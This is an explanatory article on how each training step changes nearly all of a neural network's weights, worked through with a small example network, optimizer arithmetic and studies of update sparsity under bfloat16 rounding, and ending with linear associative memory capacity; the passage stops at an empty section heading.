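# Global gradient updates: how each training batch changes nearly all of a network's weights, and what this does to learned associations

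## What a training step does to a network's weights

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. The network multiplies its input by weights, adds up the products, passes each sum through a simple function, and repeats this layer by layer until the last layer gives the output. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them in many small steps. At each step, the training program runs a batch of examples through the network, measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, and changes the weights to slightly reduce the error on those examples. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, get their abilities from a very large number of these steps.

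The correction from one batch is global, meaning that it changes almost every weight, however narrow the subject of the batch. A batch of cooking recipes changes weights that the network also uses to do sums or to name the capital of France. This sometimes puts everything learned earlier at risk, but the conclusion that every step does so combines several claims that the arithmetic of a single step shows to be separate.

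### A network with eight weights

This example uses a network with three inputs, two hidden units and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies the three inputs by its own three weights and adds the results. It outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, a rule called ReLU ("rectified linear unit"). The network's output is a weighted sum of the two hidden units' outputs. The first layer therefore has six weights and the second has two. Real networks also add an adjustable constant, the bias, to each sum, but this example leaves biases out.

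Unit 1 starts with the weights 0.2, 0.4 and −0.1, and unit 2 with 0.7, −0.1 and 0.3. The output weights for the two units are 1 and −2. Example A has the input (1, 2, 0) and the desired output 1. The hidden sums are 1.0 and 0.5, so the output is 1 × 1.0 − 2 × 0.5 = 0, which is 1 below the desired output. The loss is half the squared difference between the two, or 0.5. *Detailed Derivation of The Backpropagation Algorithm* (Alasmary, 2026) uses the same loss for a full derivation on a slightly larger network.

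The gradient lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight alone changed slightly. Backpropagation computes the gradient, working from the output towards the input. The loss changes with the output at a rate equal to output minus target, which is −1 here, so raising the output would lower the loss. A unit's error signal is the rate at which the loss changes with that unit's sum. Unit 1 feeds the output through a weight of 1, so its error signal is 1 × (−1) = −1. Unit 2 feeds it through a weight of −2, so its error signal is −2 × (−1) = 2. If the ReLU rule had switched a unit off, its error signal would have been zero, because a small change in its sum would not have affected the output.

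Deeper networks repeat this calculation. In Alasmary's running example, with layers of 3, 5, 4 and 3 nodes, a weight in the first layer influences the total error along twelve paths, through each of four nodes and then each of three outputs. Backpropagation computes each layer's error signals once and reuses them for the layer before, so a single backward pass gives the gradient for every weight without tracing each path individually. Kingma and Ba point out in *Adam* (2014) that computing all these derivatives has the same computational complexity as evaluating the function itself.

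### Why almost no entry is zero

In any layer that forms weighted sums, the weight in row j and column k of the weight matrix multiplies input k and adds the product to sum j, and it enters no other sum. A small change to that weight changes sum j by the same amount times xₖ, the k-th input. The loss then changes by δⱼ times the change in sum j, where δⱼ is the error signal of that sum. So the gradient for the weight is δⱼ × xₖ. The whole gradient matrix is the outer product of the error signals and the inputs, which is a multiplication table with the error signals down the side and the inputs along the top. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021) contains the same proof in a few lines, using the chain rule.

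For example A, the error signals are (−1, 2) and the inputs are (1, 2, 0). Each entry of the 2 by 3 gradient is an error signal times an input, so the rows are (−1, −2, 0) and (2, 4, 0). An entry is zero only if its error signal or its input is zero, so the only zeros are in the third column, where the input is zero.

A batch removes them. The loss of a batch is the average over its examples, and its gradient is the average of their gradients. Let example B have the input (0, 1, 3) and the desired output −1. The hidden sums are 0.1 and 0.8, the output is −1.5, and the error signals come to −0.5 and 1. The training program then subtracts the average gradient, multiplied by a small factor, the learning rate, from the weights. With a learning rate of 0.01 the step looks like this:

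| Weight | Before | Gradient from A | Gradient from B | Average | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 to unit 1 | 0.2 | −1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.205 |
| Input 2 to unit 1 | 0.4 | −2 | −0.5 | −1.25 | 0.4125 |
| Input 3 to unit 1 | −0.1 | 0 | −1.5 | −0.75 | −0.0925 |
| Input 1 to unit 2 | 0.7 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.69 |
| Input 2 to unit 2 | −0.1 | 4 | 1 | 2.5 | −0.125 |
| Input 3 to unit 2 | 0.3 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.285 |
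| Unit 1 to output | 1 | −1 | −0.05 | −0.525 | 1.00525 |
| Unit 2 to output | −2 | −0.5 | −0.4 | −0.45 | −1.9955 |

Each example gave a zero gradient for two weights, but not the same two, and the average gradient has no zeros. The step lowers the loss from 0.5 to about 0.355 on A and from 0.125 to about 0.052 on B. Gradient descent repeats such steps, batch after batch.

In larger networks, gradients of zero remain only where some value, such as an input pixel, is exactly zero for the entire batch. Alasmary trains a handwritten-digit classifier on 64-pixel images, with 32 units in the first layer. A pixel with the value zero leaves 32 weights without a gradient for that image, but each batch holds 128 images, and the weights get a gradient if any of those images has ink at that pixel. Zeros rarely arise inside the network because its units use the sigmoid, a smooth curve whose output and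 slope are both above zero for every finite input. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Backward Lens* (2024) sets out how every token contributes its own outer product to the gradient of each weight matrix. A batch can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, and a sum of that many non-zero terms will almost never be exactly zero.

The entries of a full gradient matrix still depend on one another. For a single example, a layer with a thousand inputs and a thousand sums has a million gradient entries, but two thousand numbers determine them all. Every row is a multiple of the same input vector, so the matrix has rank one. For n tokens, the rank is at most n. The weights therefore all change together, in a pattern determined by the batch's inputs.

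### What the optimizer adds

Few language models train by plain subtraction of the gradient. The usual rule is Adam, which Kingma and Ba introduced. It keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient g (the momentum, m) and one of its square (s):

```
m ← 0.9 m + 0.1 g
s ← 0.999 s + 0.001 g²
weight ← weight − learning rate × m / √s
```

The constants are the paper's defaults. The formula omits a correction for both averages starting at zero, and a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Multiplying all of a weight's gradients by a hundred makes both m and √s a hundred times larger, so dividing one by the other gives the same step. On the first step the corrected ratio is 1 or −1, so each of the eight weights above would move by the full learning rate, although their gradients differ more than fivefold. A weight with a tiny gradient, which would barely move under plain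 gradient descent, moves about as far as the others under Adam, provided that its gradients keep the same sign. If they alternate in sign, m stays near zero and so does the step.

Kingma and Ba describe the learning rate as approximately the maximum size of a step. A step can exceed it when a weight's gradients have been close to zero for a long time and then turn large, because m adjusts within a few steps while s takes longer. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) constructed an extreme case with 100,000 near-zero gradients followed by constant large ones, and the step peaked at 6.57 times the learning rate. They don't expect this in ordinary fine-tuning, where gradients are dense at every step.

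Momentum also moves weights whose gradient is zero in the current batch. Suppose a weight has had a steady gradient for a long time, and then its gradient is exactly zero for one batch. Its m drops by a tenth and its s hardly changes, so the weight still moves by about 0.9 of the learning rate. On the seventh such batch in a row, it still moves by about half the learning rate. This happens in a language model's first layer, which holds a separate row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. If a token does not occur in a batch, its row gets a gradient of zero. According to Keras' *Adam*, a documentation page of a widely used neural-network library, the optimizer applies momentum to such rows anyway. PyTorch's *Source code for torch.optim.sparse_adam* contains a variant that skips zero entries, so that a gradient of (0, 5, 0, 0, 9) changes two weights out of five and leaves the running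 averages of the other three unchanged.

Weight decay discourages large weights by shrinking every weight by a fixed fraction at each step, even a weight that has never received a gradient. Adam's division had weakened the decay for weights with large gradients, so Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, applied it directly to the weights. Their version, AdamW, is now the default in many frameworks, according to *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026). The fraction is the learning rate times a decay coefficient. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.1 as the typical coefficient in language-model training. With that coefficient and a learning rate of 0.001, each weight loses one part in ten thousand per step, so a weight of 0.3 that received no gradient for 10,000 steps would shrink to about 0.11. Some training runs don't use weight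 decay; Miahi and Belilovsky, for example, set the coefficient to zero.

### The contrast with a lookup table

A lookup table stores each answer separately, so writing "Astana" into the entry for Kazakhstan leaves "Paris" in the entry for France. The same separation prevents the table from generalizing, because filling in one entry provides no information about the empty ones.

An ordinary network has no such places. An association is a learned link from an input or cue to an output, such as from a country to its capital. Each one depends on weights that also serve many other associations. Even in the small network, the step in the table moves the answer to the input (1, 0, 0) from −1.2 to about −1.17, although neither A nor B has that input.

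Whether this shift is good or bad depends on the right answer. If the right answer is −1, the network has improved on an input it never trained on, which is called transfer. Without transfer, training would be of little use beyond the training examples. If the right answer is −1.5, the same shift is interference, meaning that training on something else has made this association worse. Catastrophic forgetting is severe interference, in which a network trained only on new material rapidly loses much of what it learned earlier. Researchers first demonstrated it in small networks in 1989, and *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) still lists it as a striking weakness of deep networks compared with the human brain.

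### Three claims in one phrase

"Every update is global" can mean that nearly every weight receives a non-zero gradient. This is hard to avoid in an ordinary network, because each example's gradient for a layer's weight matrix is the outer product of the layer's input and the error signal at its output, so a weight's gradient is zero only if one of the two values multiplied to produce it is zero.

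The claim that a training step changes nearly all of a network's weights can also mean that nearly every stored weight holds a different number afterward. Dense gradients, in which most entries are non-zero, do not guarantee this, because computers store weights with a limited number of digits and a small enough change is lost to rounding. In reinforcement-learning fine-tuning, which trains a model on its own scored answers, Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of gradient entries were non-zero, but about 99% of the 16-bit weight values did not change from one step to the next.

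The claim can also mean that the step changes, and probably damages, what the network has learned about unrelated things. People usually care about this meaning, but it does not follow from the claim about gradients. For example, when the small network is given the input (6, −3, 1), its two hidden sums before the step are −0.1 and 4.8. The step changes all six weights in the first layer, but the changes cancel exactly for this input, so the sums stay the same. Only the small change in the output weights affects the answer, which goes from −9.6 to about −9.58. Alasmary is suitably careful in saying that the gradient of one example shows how to reduce the error on that example, and that following it "may increase the errors of the other examples".

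A step that changes only a few weights can still be harmful. If we restore the original weights and flip the sign of the weight from unit 2 to the output, the other seven weights stay the same, but the network's answer to (6, −3, 1) changes from −9.6 to 9.6.

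## How many weights change in one step

Language models usually run with their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with about three significant decimal digits, so an update that is small relative to a weight gets rounded away and leaves the weight unchanged. The share of weights that change in one step therefore depends on the gradient, the learning rate and the size of the weights. In reinforcement-learning (RL) fine-tuning, about 1% of weights change. The share should be much larger in pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text, although that estimate is calculated rather than measured.

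### Rounding to 16 bits

A bfloat16 number has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the digits. The exponent sets which two powers of two the number lies between, and the seven digit bits divide that range into 128 equal gaps. The gap is 1/128 between 1 and 2, and 1/16 between 8 and 16. A weight that sits exactly on a storable value must change by at least half a gap to round to a different one. Half a gap is between 1/512 and 1/256 of the weight's size, and Miahi and Belilovsky use |w|/256 as the rule of thumb for a weight w.

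Suppose the program rounds the exact weights of the previous section's eight-weight network to bfloat16 before and after the step. With the learning rate of 0.01, all eight rounded weights change. With a learning rate of 0.001, every move is a tenth as large, and only three rounded weights change: the two that start at −0.1 and the one that starts at 0.3. The other five keep their old values, although their gradients are not zero. The weight of −2, for example, would have to move by about 0.004 to round to a different value, but it moves by only 0.00045.

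### The measurement

Miahi and Belilovsky studied this because many RL systems generate the model's answers on separate machines, which need the new weights after each update. For a model with 7 billion parameters, a full copy takes 14 gigabytes, but a compressed list of the bfloat16 weights that changed takes about 140 megabytes. The receiving machine can rebuild the model exactly from this list.

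Miahi and Belilovsky trained five open models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, on competition-style math problems. Each run lasted 400 steps, and they repeated it with four random seeds. At each step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 problems, a program scored the answers, mostly for correctness, and the update made the better-scoring answers more likely. The optimizer was Adam with a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶. After each step they rounded every weight to bfloat16 and compared it, bit for bit, with its rounded value one step earlier. The share of weights that match is the update sparsity.

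Fewer than 1% of the gradient entries were exactly zero in every model and at every learning rate tested. Yet an average step left about 99% of the weights unchanged, with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points during training, and every step left more than 98% unchanged. The remaining 1% still amounts to about 70 million weights in the largest model.

More than 98% of the weights had the same value eight steps later. If each step had changed a different 1% of the weights, only about 92% would have stayed the same, so many of the changes must fall on the same weights again or undo earlier changes.

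The start of training, when the learning rate rose from zero to its full value over 20 steps, provides a check on the cause. Update sparsity began near 100%, fell to about 98% around step 20, and then recovered to between 99 and 99.5%. Miahi and Belilovsky attribute the recovery to the lag between Adam's two running averages, which makes steps temporarily larger while gradients are growing. When they varied the learning rate directly, higher rates changed more weights. Training became unstable above about 5 × 10⁻⁶, so the learning rates that work for this kind of RL also leave most rounded weights unchanged.

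### How far one Adam step can go

Adam multiplies the learning rate by m/√s, where m is the momentum, a running average of the gradients, and s is a running average of their squares. With the default constants, the latest gradient has a share of 0.1 in m, and its square has a share of 0.001 in s. Older gradients fade faster from m than from s, so after a long run every gradient's share in s is at least a hundredth of its share in m.

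This limits each step to ten times the learning rate. If the squared gradients were averaged with m's shares, the result would be at most 100 times s. It would also be at least m², because an average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average. So s is at least m²/100, and m/√s is at most 10. Several recent model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, use 0.95 instead of 0.999 for the average of squares, which lowers the limit to about 1.4 times the learning rate.

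Miahi and Belilovsky did not measure m/√s during training, but they expect it to stay near 1, well below the limit of ten. They use the learning rate as the size of a typical step.

A step of 3 × 10⁻⁶ can change a weight only if the weight is smaller than about 256 × 3 × 10⁻⁶, or 0.00077. Between 94.8 and 97.6% of the weights in the five models are larger than this, and the median weight ranges from about 0.010 to 0.018, depending on the model. For a weight of 0.01, the threshold is 0.01/256, or about 3.9 × 10⁻⁵, which is 13 times the step. By this estimate, the optimizer would have to push the weight in the same direction about 13 times before its rounded value changed. The exact half-gap at 0.01 is slightly smaller, so a weight that started in the middle of its rounding interval would change on the eleventh step.

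The following table gives the results of the same calculation for other learning rates. The values are calculated from the |w|/256 rule for steps equal to the full learning rate, not measured.

| Learning rate | Example of use | Largest weight that one step changes | Steps in one direction to change a weight of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10⁻⁶ | RL fine-tuning | 0.00026 | about 39 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | RL fine-tuning | 0.00077 | about 13 |
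| 1 × 10⁻⁵ | Supervised fine-tuning | 0.0026 | about 4 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁴ | Pretraining | 0.077 | 1 |

At the pretraining rate, a full-sized step is nearly eight times the threshold for a weight of 0.01. In each of the five models, 95% of the weights are smaller than 0.056, so such a step would change almost all of them. Many steps are smaller, because gradients from different batches partly cancel in the momentum and pretraining usually begins and ends with a lower learning rate. Even a step a tenth of the full size would cover about half the gap between neighboring values at 0.01. If the exact weights are spread evenly between rounding boundaries, about half of the weights of that size would change at each such step. The 99% figure therefore applies to fine-tuning with very small steps, not to training in general.

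### Where the hidden changes go

If the program kept only the bfloat16 weights, a thousand small steps in the same direction could leave a weight unchanged, because each would be lost to rounding. The usual solution, called mixed precision, is for the optimizer to keep a master copy of each weight in float32, a 32-bit format, and add every step to that copy. The program then rounds the master copy to bfloat16 whenever it runs the network. Near 0.01, neighboring float32 values are about a billionth apart, so a step of 3 × 10⁻⁶ covers some 3,000 of these gaps and is recorded in the master copy. After a dozen or so steps, the total change is large enough to alter the rounded weight, and until then the network runs with the old value.

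Miahi and Belilovsky describe their setup inconsistently. They report float32 master copies in the main text, but in an appendix they call the main runs "pure BF16", in which changes hidden by rounding would be lost for good. The appendix also describes a separate run of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with float32 master copies. In that run, more than 99.4% of the rounded weights stayed the same at each step, while accuracy on math problems rose steadily. For this model, at least, the result does not depend on discarding small changes.

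Fewer weights change than the step size would suggest. Neighboring bfloat16 values near 0.01 differ by about 20 times the learning rate. If every master copy moved by the full learning rate at each step, and the copies were spread evenly between rounding boundaries, about one weight in 20 would change per step, but the observed share is one in a hundred or less. Miahi and Belilovsky's explanation is that gradients often alternate in sign, which keeps the momentum small, and that many master copies sit near the middle of their rounding interval.

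### Whole training runs

Hidden changes can build up and become visible over hundreds or thousands of steps, but a large share of weights still end an RL run with the value they started with. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models from before and after RL, trained with a range of methods, and found that 68.5 to 96% of the weights were unchanged. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a large reasoning model, 86% of the weights were unchanged after more than 8,000 RL steps. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on fixed example answers, left only 6 to 15% unchanged.

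Nearly every layer and every type of weight matrix had a similar share of changed weights. The exception was the normalization layers, which rescale the signals between other layers and hardly changed. Rounding alone may explain this. Normalization weights are often close to 1, and at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ a weight of 1 needs about 1,300 steps in the same direction before its bfloat16 value changes.

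Mukherjee and colleagues also measured the rank of the changes, which is the number of independent directions in a matrix. On average it was more than 99% of the maximum, so the changes, though sparse, were not confined to a few directions.

These percentages depend on what counts as unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. With a tolerance a thousand times stricter, the unchanged share fell from 96 to 72% in one model and from 81 to 52% in another, but stayed at 68% in a third. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object that a fixed tolerance does not suit bfloat16, because the gaps between its values grow with the size of the weight. A weight that doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002 crosses about 134 of these gaps, yet a tolerance of 0.00001 counts it as unchanged. They instead used a relative tolerance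 small enough to detect any difference between two bfloat16 values. By this count, RL left 36 to 92% of the weights unchanged, and supervised fine-tuning left 0.6 to 19%. The lowest RL figures came from two versions of a model with an unusually long and varied training run.

Estimates of the share of unchanged weights can differ even for the same model. For DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with RL on math, Zhu and colleagues report 54%. *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) and *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) both report 77%. Yu, Ma and colleagues rounded the weights from before and after training to bfloat16 and counted only exact matches as unchanged. The published file for this model contains 32-bit numbers, which probably explains the gap, since a relative tolerance of 0.1%, applied before rounding, would detect changes that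 bfloat16 hides. RL and supervised fine-tuning still differ under all of these counting methods, but a single percentage is hard to interpret without knowing which method produced it.

### Why so many weights look unchanged

There are competing explanations, and they disagree about whether the unchanged weights received any push at all.

Mukherjee and colleagues concluded that most of a model's weights never change during reinforcement learning (RL). They examined 21 saved versions of a model from one RL run. About 20% of the weights had changed by the end, another 8% had changed and then returned to their starting values, and the remaining 70% or so were "untouched". They then repeated the training, updating only the 20% that had changed, and did the same for a model trained on pairs of better and worse answers. Both restricted models matched or beat the fully trained ones on every test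 they reported. They attribute the sparsity to the fact that RL trains a model on text to which it already assigns high probability, so little needs to change. In support, they found that supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left 91% of its weights unchanged, while preference training on unfamiliar text left only 7 to 8% unchanged.

An unchanged stored value does not imply a zero gradient. Miahi and Belilovsky recorded the gradients and found almost no zeros. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) repeated its training in float32, and the model performed identically but the sparsity disappeared. If most weights had received no gradient, they would have stayed the same in float32 too.

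The frozen-weight experiment shows that training can do without most of the weights, but it is weaker evidence that those weights play no part in ordinary training. Mukherjee and colleagues report that the restricted and the full model agree on every weight to within 0.0001, but that tolerance is 200 times their learning rate. In the seven models that Yu and colleagues trained or collected for their main analysis, between 85 and 99.98% of the weights ended up that close to their values before training. Yu and colleagues also ran a similar frozen-weight experiment and added a control with randomly chosen weights. The choice of weights made a modest difference. On competition math, accuracy peaked at 35.5% with full training, 35.1% when they trained only the weights that had changed in the full run, and 32.9% when they trained the same number of random weights.

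Rounding and small steps are enough to explain the sparsity of a single step. If they are the cause, raising the learning rate should remove the sparsity, and Zhu and colleagues found that it largely did. Over a whole run, however, the master copies accumulate small steps until the total is large enough to survive rounding. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which Zhu and colleagues used for their training, a weight of 0.01 changes after about 39 steps in the same direction. If most weights moved steadily, a run of several thousand steps would leave hardly any unchanged. So most of the unchanged weights must have drifted back and forth, or moved by much less than the learning rate per step.

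Zhu and colleagues therefore argue that RL consistently tends to make its larger changes in the same places, and that rounding only makes this bias visible. They compared five RL runs that started from the same model but used different data and methods. In one block of the network, they divided the number of weights that changed in both of two runs by the number that changed in either. The result was 0.55 to 0.60, depending on the matrix, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. The changed weights formed stripes along the rows or columns of the matrices, and in a separate run the stripes stayed in place as training continued.

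Their explanation is that each RL step changes the model's outputs only a little, and that a pretrained network is much more sensitive in some directions than in others, so the updates end up mostly in the less sensitive directions. To test this, they rotated matrices and reordered parts of the attention mechanism in selected layers, without changing the function the network computed. They then trained the network with RL and compared the positions of the changed weights with those from an unaltered network. The overlap dropped to chance in the rewritten layers but stayed high in the others.

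This is good evidence that the starting weights determine where visible changes appear, but it doesn't distinguish as well between a bias in the updates and rounding. Small weights change visibly sooner because the gaps between representable values are narrower near zero. Runs that start from the same model have their small weights in the same places, so rounding alone would produce some overlap between them. Rewriting a layer moves its small weights to new positions, so rounding would also make the overlap disappear. Zhu and colleagues found that small weights changed more often than chance, which fits both explanations.

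The float32 control does not resolve this either, because in float32 even a tiny movement counts as a change. A better test would check whether the largest float32 movements occur in the same weights across runs, after adjusting for weight size. Until someone does this, the safest reading is that rounding is necessary for the observed sparsity and that unevenly distributed updates probably contribute to it over long runs.

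### Does the source of the training text matter?

On-policy distillation partly tests the idea that training on familiar text leads to sparse weight changes. A student model writes its own answers, as in RL, but a teacher model gives feedback on every token, so the student gets as much guidance as in supervised fine-tuning. If RL's weight changes are sparse because its feedback is limited, often to a single score for a whole answer, then the changes under on-policy distillation should not be sparse.

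Training with detailed feedback can leave most weights unchanged. Yu and colleagues compared seven pairs of models from before and after on-policy distillation, which gives such feedback, and found that 64 to 83% of the weights were unchanged. When they trained one of the starting models on fixed answers from each of two teachers, only 27% and 29% were unchanged.

It is harder to say whether the student's own text is the cause. The supervised runs used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, ten times that of the distillation runs from the same model, and went through their data three times instead of once. By the calculation in the table above, a weight of 0.01 changes after about 4 steps in one direction at the higher rate and about 39 at the lower. The difference in learning rate alone could produce a large part of the gap. A fair comparison would use the same learning rate and number of steps for both.

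Individual models also break the pattern. Yu and colleagues include one RL-trained model, JustRL, with only 35% of its weights unchanged, and Wu and colleagues list a supervised model with 60% unchanged. In another experiment, Miahi and Belilovsky trained the model on answers it had written up to 31 steps earlier, and more than 98.5% of the rounded weights still stayed the same at each step. Because 31 such steps change the model very little, those answers were still close to what it would currently write, but the result does show that most weights can stay the same even when the text is not perfectly fresh.

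Yu and colleagues also qualify the finding that the changes have nearly full rank. Their distillation changes had full rank too, but a few directions accounted for much of the total change. They kept only the strongest 1% of directions in the change to each attention and feed-forward matrix, scaled the result up to the original size and added it to the starting model. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, the starting model scored 29%, the fully trained one 39% and the reconstructed one 41%. The same procedure reduced a supervised model's score to under 2%. Weak and strong directions count equally toward rank, so a full-rank change can still have most of its effect in a few directions.

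### Weights that get no gradient

Some weights have a gradient of exactly zero, because of how the network is built or because of a choice by the person training it.

The simplest case of an unchanged weight is a frozen one, which the training program is set not to update. Some methods freeze most of a network to limit forgetting. Miahi and Belilovsky trained the full models, so frozen weights do not affect their figures.

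The weights into and out of a ReLU unit also get no gradient if the unit outputs zero for every token in the batch. If the unit is active for even one token, most of these weights do get a gradient. The Qwen, Llama and Gemma models in these experiments use smooth activation functions, which rarely output exactly zero, instead of ReLU.

Mixture-of-experts models are a more substantial exception. Some of their layers contain many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. An expert that receives no tokens from the batch gets no gradient. This can happen to many experts when the batch is one short text, but it should be rare in a full batch. If a router chose 8 of 128 experts at random for each token, the chance of a particular expert receiving none of 1,000 tokens would be less than one in a billion billion. Real routers do not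 choose at random, and an expert that specializes in a rare language, for example, may go longer without tokens. In Zhu and colleagues' list, the only model whose name identifies it as a mixture-of-experts model had the highest share of unchanged weights, 92%, but a single model cannot show whether experts that received no tokens were the reason.

The exception that affects the most weights in an ordinary language model is the input embedding, the first layer's table with one row per token. Rows for tokens absent from the batch get no gradient through the input. Qwen2.5-7B, the largest model that Miahi and Belilovsky trained, has a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, and its input embedding contains about 545 million weights, or 7% of the model. A batch of 512 math answers can contain up to a million tokens, but most of them are repeats. Even if 20,000 different tokens occurred, 87% of the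 rows would get no gradient. Those rows contain more than 6% of all the weights in the model, which seems inconsistent with a figure of less than 1% zeros.

The output layer resolves the conflict for the four smaller models. A language model predicts the next token by giving every token in its vocabulary a probability, and training adjusts all of these probabilities, including those of tokens that do not occur in the batch. Every row of the output matrix therefore gets a gradient. The four smaller models use the same matrix for input and output, so the rows of absent tokens get their gradient from the output side.

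The conflict remains for Qwen2.5-7B, which keeps the two matrices separate. Miahi and Belilovsky do not break their figure down by embedding rows. They may have averaged the share of zero gradients over the model's weight arrays rather than over its individual weights. Yu and colleagues count 339 arrays in this model, so an input embedding whose gradients were almost all zero would raise such an average by only about 0.3 percentage points. Wu and colleagues observed that input embeddings rarely change under either RL or supervised fine-tuning, which fits the idea that most rows get no gradient in models with separate matrices. The true share of zero gradients in Qwen2.5-7B may therefore be closer to 7% than to 1%. Even so, zero gradients would explain only a small part of the 99% of weights that stay the same from one step to the next.

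## How one set of weights stores many associations

The linear associative memory is the simplest system that stores many associations in the same weights. It is a single matrix, simple enough that one can calculate exactly how learning one association changes the recall of another.

### Storing associations on top of one another

Each association consists of a key, which is a vector (a list of numbers) for the cue, and a value, which is a vector for the answer. To store the association, the memory adds the outer product of the value and the key to its weight matrix. This is the same kind of multiplication table as a layer's gradient for one example, here with the value down the side and the key along the top. After n associations, the matrix W is the sum of n such tables:

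```
W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … + vₙkₙᵀ
```

To recall an answer, the memory multiplies the matrix by a key. Each table then returns its own value, scaled by the overlap between its key and the key presented. The overlap is the dot product: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add the results. A key of length 1 has an overlap of 1 with itself, so presenting k₁ gives

```
W k₁ = v₁ + (k₂·k₁) v₂ + … + (kₙ·k₁) vₙ
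```

Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory*, call the first term the signal and the rest the noise. The noise vanishes if all the keys are at right angles to each other, but a space of d dimensions can contain at most d such keys.

Suppose France has the key (0.6, 0.8) and Paris the value (1, 1), while Kazakhstan has the key (−0.28, 0.96) and Astana the value (1, −1). Both keys have length 1, and their overlap is 0.6, which is high for two separate subjects.

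| Matrix | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| France → Paris | 0.6, 0.8 | 0.6, 0.8 |
| Kazakhstan → Astana | −0.28, 0.96 | 0.28, −0.96 |
| Sum | 0.32, 1.76 | 0.88, −0.16 |

Storing the second association changes all four weights. The output for France is now (1.6, 0.4), which is Paris plus 0.6 times Astana. The memory's answer is the candidate with the largest dot product with the output. The dot product is 2 for Paris and 1.2 for Astana, so the answer is still Paris.

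A third association can change the answer for France. Suppose the memory also links Nur-Sultan, a former name of Astana, to the value for Astana, using the key (1, 0). This key also has an overlap of 0.6 with the key for France. The output for France becomes Paris plus 1.2 times Astana. Paris scores 2 and Astana scores 2.4, so the memory now gives Astana as the capital of France. With only one of the two new associations, Paris would still have had the higher score.

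### What a correction passes on

Gradient descent corrects errors instead of adding whole values. With a squared-error loss, the update for one example is proportional to the outer product of the error and the key. If the answer to B is off by a vector e, adding e k_Bᵀ to the matrix corrects it completely and shifts the answer to A by e times the overlap of the two keys. With an overlap of 0.1, the answer to A shifts by 10% of the correction, and with zero overlap it stays the same, even if every weight has changed. The hidden sums for the input (6, −3, 1) stayed the same in the eight-weight network because that input has zero overlap with both training inputs.

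A memory that holds only the French association returns (0.6, 0.6) for Kazakhstan, so the correction is (0.4, −1.6). 60% of this correction also applies to France, moving its output from (1, 1) to (1.24, 0.04). Paris still scores higher, but only by 1.28 to 1.2. Training on France again would repair the damage and slightly disturb Kazakhstan. Each further round through the two examples multiplies the remaining error by 0.36, so both answers soon become almost exact. The damage lasts only without rehearsal, meaning that training never returns to France.

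With more dimensions, large overlaps between random keys become rare. Two random keys of length 1 in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d, and the overlap is equally likely to be positive or negative. Suppose the memory learns A once, then receives N corrections of length 1 with random keys and unrelated directions, without rehearsing A. Each correction shifts the answer to A by about 1/√d. The shifts partly cancel, as in a random walk, so together they add noise of about √(N/d). With d = 1,000, ten corrections add noise of about 0.1, which has little effect, but a thousand add noise of about 1, which is as large as the original value.

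### How many associations fit

Noise of that size is a serious problem if a later layer needs the value itself. Picking the right answer from a list is much easier, because the noise is spread over all d directions and only the part along a wrong answer's direction affects that answer's score. Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, calculate that with n random associations, the right answer scores about 1, while a typical wrong answer scores about √n/d away from zero. For 10,000 associations in 1,000 dimensions, the noise is more than three times as long as the value, yet a typical wrong answer's score is only about 0.1 away from zero.

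Recall fails if the highest wrong score exceeds the right answer's score of 1. The highest score among 10,000 wrong answers is about 0.4, but among 100,000 it would be about 1.4. In general, the highest of n random scores is roughly √(2 ln n) times the typical size, where ln is the natural logarithm. Setting the highest wrong score equal to 1 gives d² = 2n ln n. Barnfield and colleagues prove that this is the exact limit for large memories with random keys and values. Some matrix almost certainly recalls every association if d² is above this limit by any fixed percentage, and almost certainly none does if d² is below it by any fixed percentage. For d = 1,000, the formula gives about 46,000 associations in a million weights, or some 20 weights for each.

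The plain sum of outer products reaches only about a quarter of this capacity, because it needs d² to exceed 8n ln n. In *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026) explain that the plain sum scatters the scores of right answers widely, so a few fall below those of wrong answers, while the best matrix lifts each right score just above the highest wrong one. This suggests that a nearly full memory is fragile, since a small later shift can drop a right score below a wrong one.

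Overlap between keys also makes this capacity possible. Keys at right angles don't interfere with each other, but Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) note in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* that a memory using such keys holds at most d associations, or 1,000 in this example. Random keys, which overlap slightly, raise the limit to nearly d². The gain depends on each key having its own answer. If many keys share a few answers, their noise adds up in the same directions, as it did for Astana, and capacity can fall back to about d.

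### Why sparse features can share dimensions

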